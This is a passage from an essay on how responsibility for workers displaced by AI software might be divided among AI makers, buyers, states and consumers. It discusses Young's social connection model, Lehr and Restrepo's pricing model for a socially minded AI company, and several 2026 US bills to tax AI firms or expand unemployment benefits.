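Young does not list causal distance among the factors that bear on how much each party owes. A maker that knows in detail what its next product will be able to do has a great deal of power, and may owe more than a smaller firm that sells directly to the employer. Customers who pay less because of the software are privileged in Young's sense. The workers also have duties, such as organising.

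In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if nobody is ever to blame for ignoring a responsibility of this kind, people can ignore it for ever. She answered that those who fail to do their part do become blameworthy, and this seems right. A maker would then start out blameless and could become blameworthy by refusing, year after year, to support any remedy. But Young's model applies only if the displacement is part of an injustice, and someone who thinks the labour market is fair and unemployment benefits are adequate can reject that premise.

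### What each view asks of whom

The table shows how these writers' principles would apply if a maker sold AI support software honestly and the buyer then lawfully dismissed 40 people. None of the writers was discussing such software.

| View | Maker | Buyer | State | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair competition (Mill) | Nothing beyond honest dealing | The notice and pay it has agreed to | Help for displaced workers, and slower change if necessary | Nothing directly |
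| Debt for a justified act (*Vincent*) | Nothing, unless it overrode a right of the workers | Severance pay, if workers have a claim to their jobs | Deciding whether they have one | Nothing |
| Outcome responsibility (Honoré, Adams) | Perhaps a smaller share of the loss | A larger share | Rules for dividing it | Little, having little control |
| Social connection (Young) | Warning of what is coming, slower release, support for a common fund | Consultation and retraining | Organising the fund | Political support and a willingness to pay |

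The state has a role in every row, but the maker has a duty to pay in only some. Retraining has a mixed record, but it can help. For decades the United States paid for training and extended benefits for workers who lost their jobs to imports, which are also a form of lawful competition. Benjamin Hyman found in 2018 that workers who retrained through this programme gave up about $10,000 while they trained, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more than similar workers. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

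A common fund avoids the need to trace a particular loss to a particular product. Slower release is harder to organise, because buyers can turn to a rival.

### How a socially minded maker would set its price

A maker can slow the spread of its own product by charging more for it. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what an AI company that cared about more than profit would charge for software that can do a human job. They begin with a standard formula for a company without competitors. If *P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, profit is highest when

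(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1 / *ε*

A socially minded company replaces the 1 with a number *M*, which has four parts:

- 1, for profit;
- minus a weight for the welfare of households, which lowers the price because cheaper AI lets the economy produce more;
- a distributional term, which raises the price if the AI competes with poor households and lowers it if it competes with rich ones;
- a stability term, which raises the price to protect workers from falling below their former wages.

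Lehr and Restrepo then calculate the price of AI for 525 American occupations. They assume that an AI can do the work of each occupation at half the cost of labour, and that workers leave the occupation at a rate of 4 per cent a year. The table gives the resulting markups, or how far the price exceeds the cost of supplying the AI.

| What the company values | Markup at first | Markup in the long run |
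|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% |
| Profit and welfare, with extra weight for poorer households ("welfarist") | About 15%, or 14% for the best-paid jobs | About 20% |
| Profit and stable wages ("conservative") | Above the profit-only level, especially for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| All of these | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |

Suppose a job pays $40,000, so the AI costs $20,000 a year to run. The profit-only company would charge $26,400 and the welfarist company about $23,000. In the model, AI and human work are interchangeable, so anyone still doing the job would earn the price of the AI. That worker would earn about $3,400 more a year at the higher price. But the welfarist company charges less because buyers would pay the extra amount on every unit of AI work, and under that company there would be about four times as much AI work as people used to do.

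The company's concern for the poor hardly changes this. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households earn no wages. The conservative company charges more because it counts each percentage cut in wages as a loss and ignores the benefit of cheaper goods. It becomes less cautious as workers move to other occupations.

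Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a company with great market power does the most good by not exploiting it, except perhaps at the very start. They also argue against taxing such companies, whose high prices already protect workers at consumers' expense. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, which would pay such a tax, but readers can judge the argument by its assumptions.

Two of those assumptions fit the support desk badly. Wages fall in the model but nobody is unemployed, so the model leaves out much of what Davis and von Wachter measured. The calculations also assume that a 1 per cent fall in price raises demand for the work by 3 per cent. Cheaper support is unlikely to bring in that many more complaints, so the gain from a low price is probably smaller than calculated.

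The conclusion also depends on weak competition, as Lehr and Restrepo point out. If several makers already sell close to cost, lower prices can achieve little more, and protecting workers becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. They calculate that a government with no other tools, caring equally about welfare and stability, would at first want prices 7 per cent above cost for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 per cent above cost for AI that replaces the highest-paid. It could raise prices to those levels with a tax that would later fall to zero. A government with a generous safety net would need a smaller tax, and so would have less reason to want restraint from makers.

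### Proposals to divide the cost

Nwulu and Adepoju (2026), in *Tripartite Accountability in AI-Driven Workforce Displacement*, propose that employers prepare their staff for change early, workers retrain and bargain collectively, and governments provide a safety net and help pay for training. They argue that public money is necessary because employers train too few workers when those they train may leave for a competitor.

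This scheme does not treat AI makers as a separate group. That is odd, because Nwulu and Adepoju base the employers' duties on the theory that a company should consider everyone its decisions affect, including people with whom it has no contract. By that standard, an AI maker would also have duties to its customers' employees.

Several American politicians would have the makers pay first. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* in August. The bill would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs in areas such as housing and child care. A company would pay the larger of two amounts, a percentage of the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of text that a model processes) or a percentage of its AI revenue. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*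 (2026), the rates would start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and rise with unemployment.

At 3 per cent, a maker large enough to owe the tax would pay $12,000 a year on the $400,000 contract at the support desk, where the workers stand to lose $2.24 million in total. The tax would also apply to sales that displaced nobody, so it works more like an insurance premium than damages. It would rise with unemployment even if a banking crisis caused the job losses.

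Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026 would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms to finance an "AI Horizon Fund". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid later, and that unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 per cent of former wages for 26 weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. Neither bill had a co-sponsor in late September. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

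These levies depend on a company's sales, profits or size, not on what it promises its customers, so they would treat the helpful-tool maker and the labour-saving maker alike. Representative Casar's bill makes one exception based on use. Casar says that for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the tax would fall on the company that deploys the model rather than its maker, and only if that company uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

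A legislature that thinks the buyer should always pay could instead charge employers a layoff tax or a surcharge for displaced workers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists both, alongside taxes on tokens and AI revenue. A layoff tax follows the staffing decision more closely, but it would miss jobs that firms never fill, and a struggling firm might owe it for cuts unrelated to AI.

None of the federal bills has become law, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that AI legislation would be unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The plans it describes cover electricity costs, safety testing and liability for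 harmful AI behaviour, but not a levy for displaced workers.
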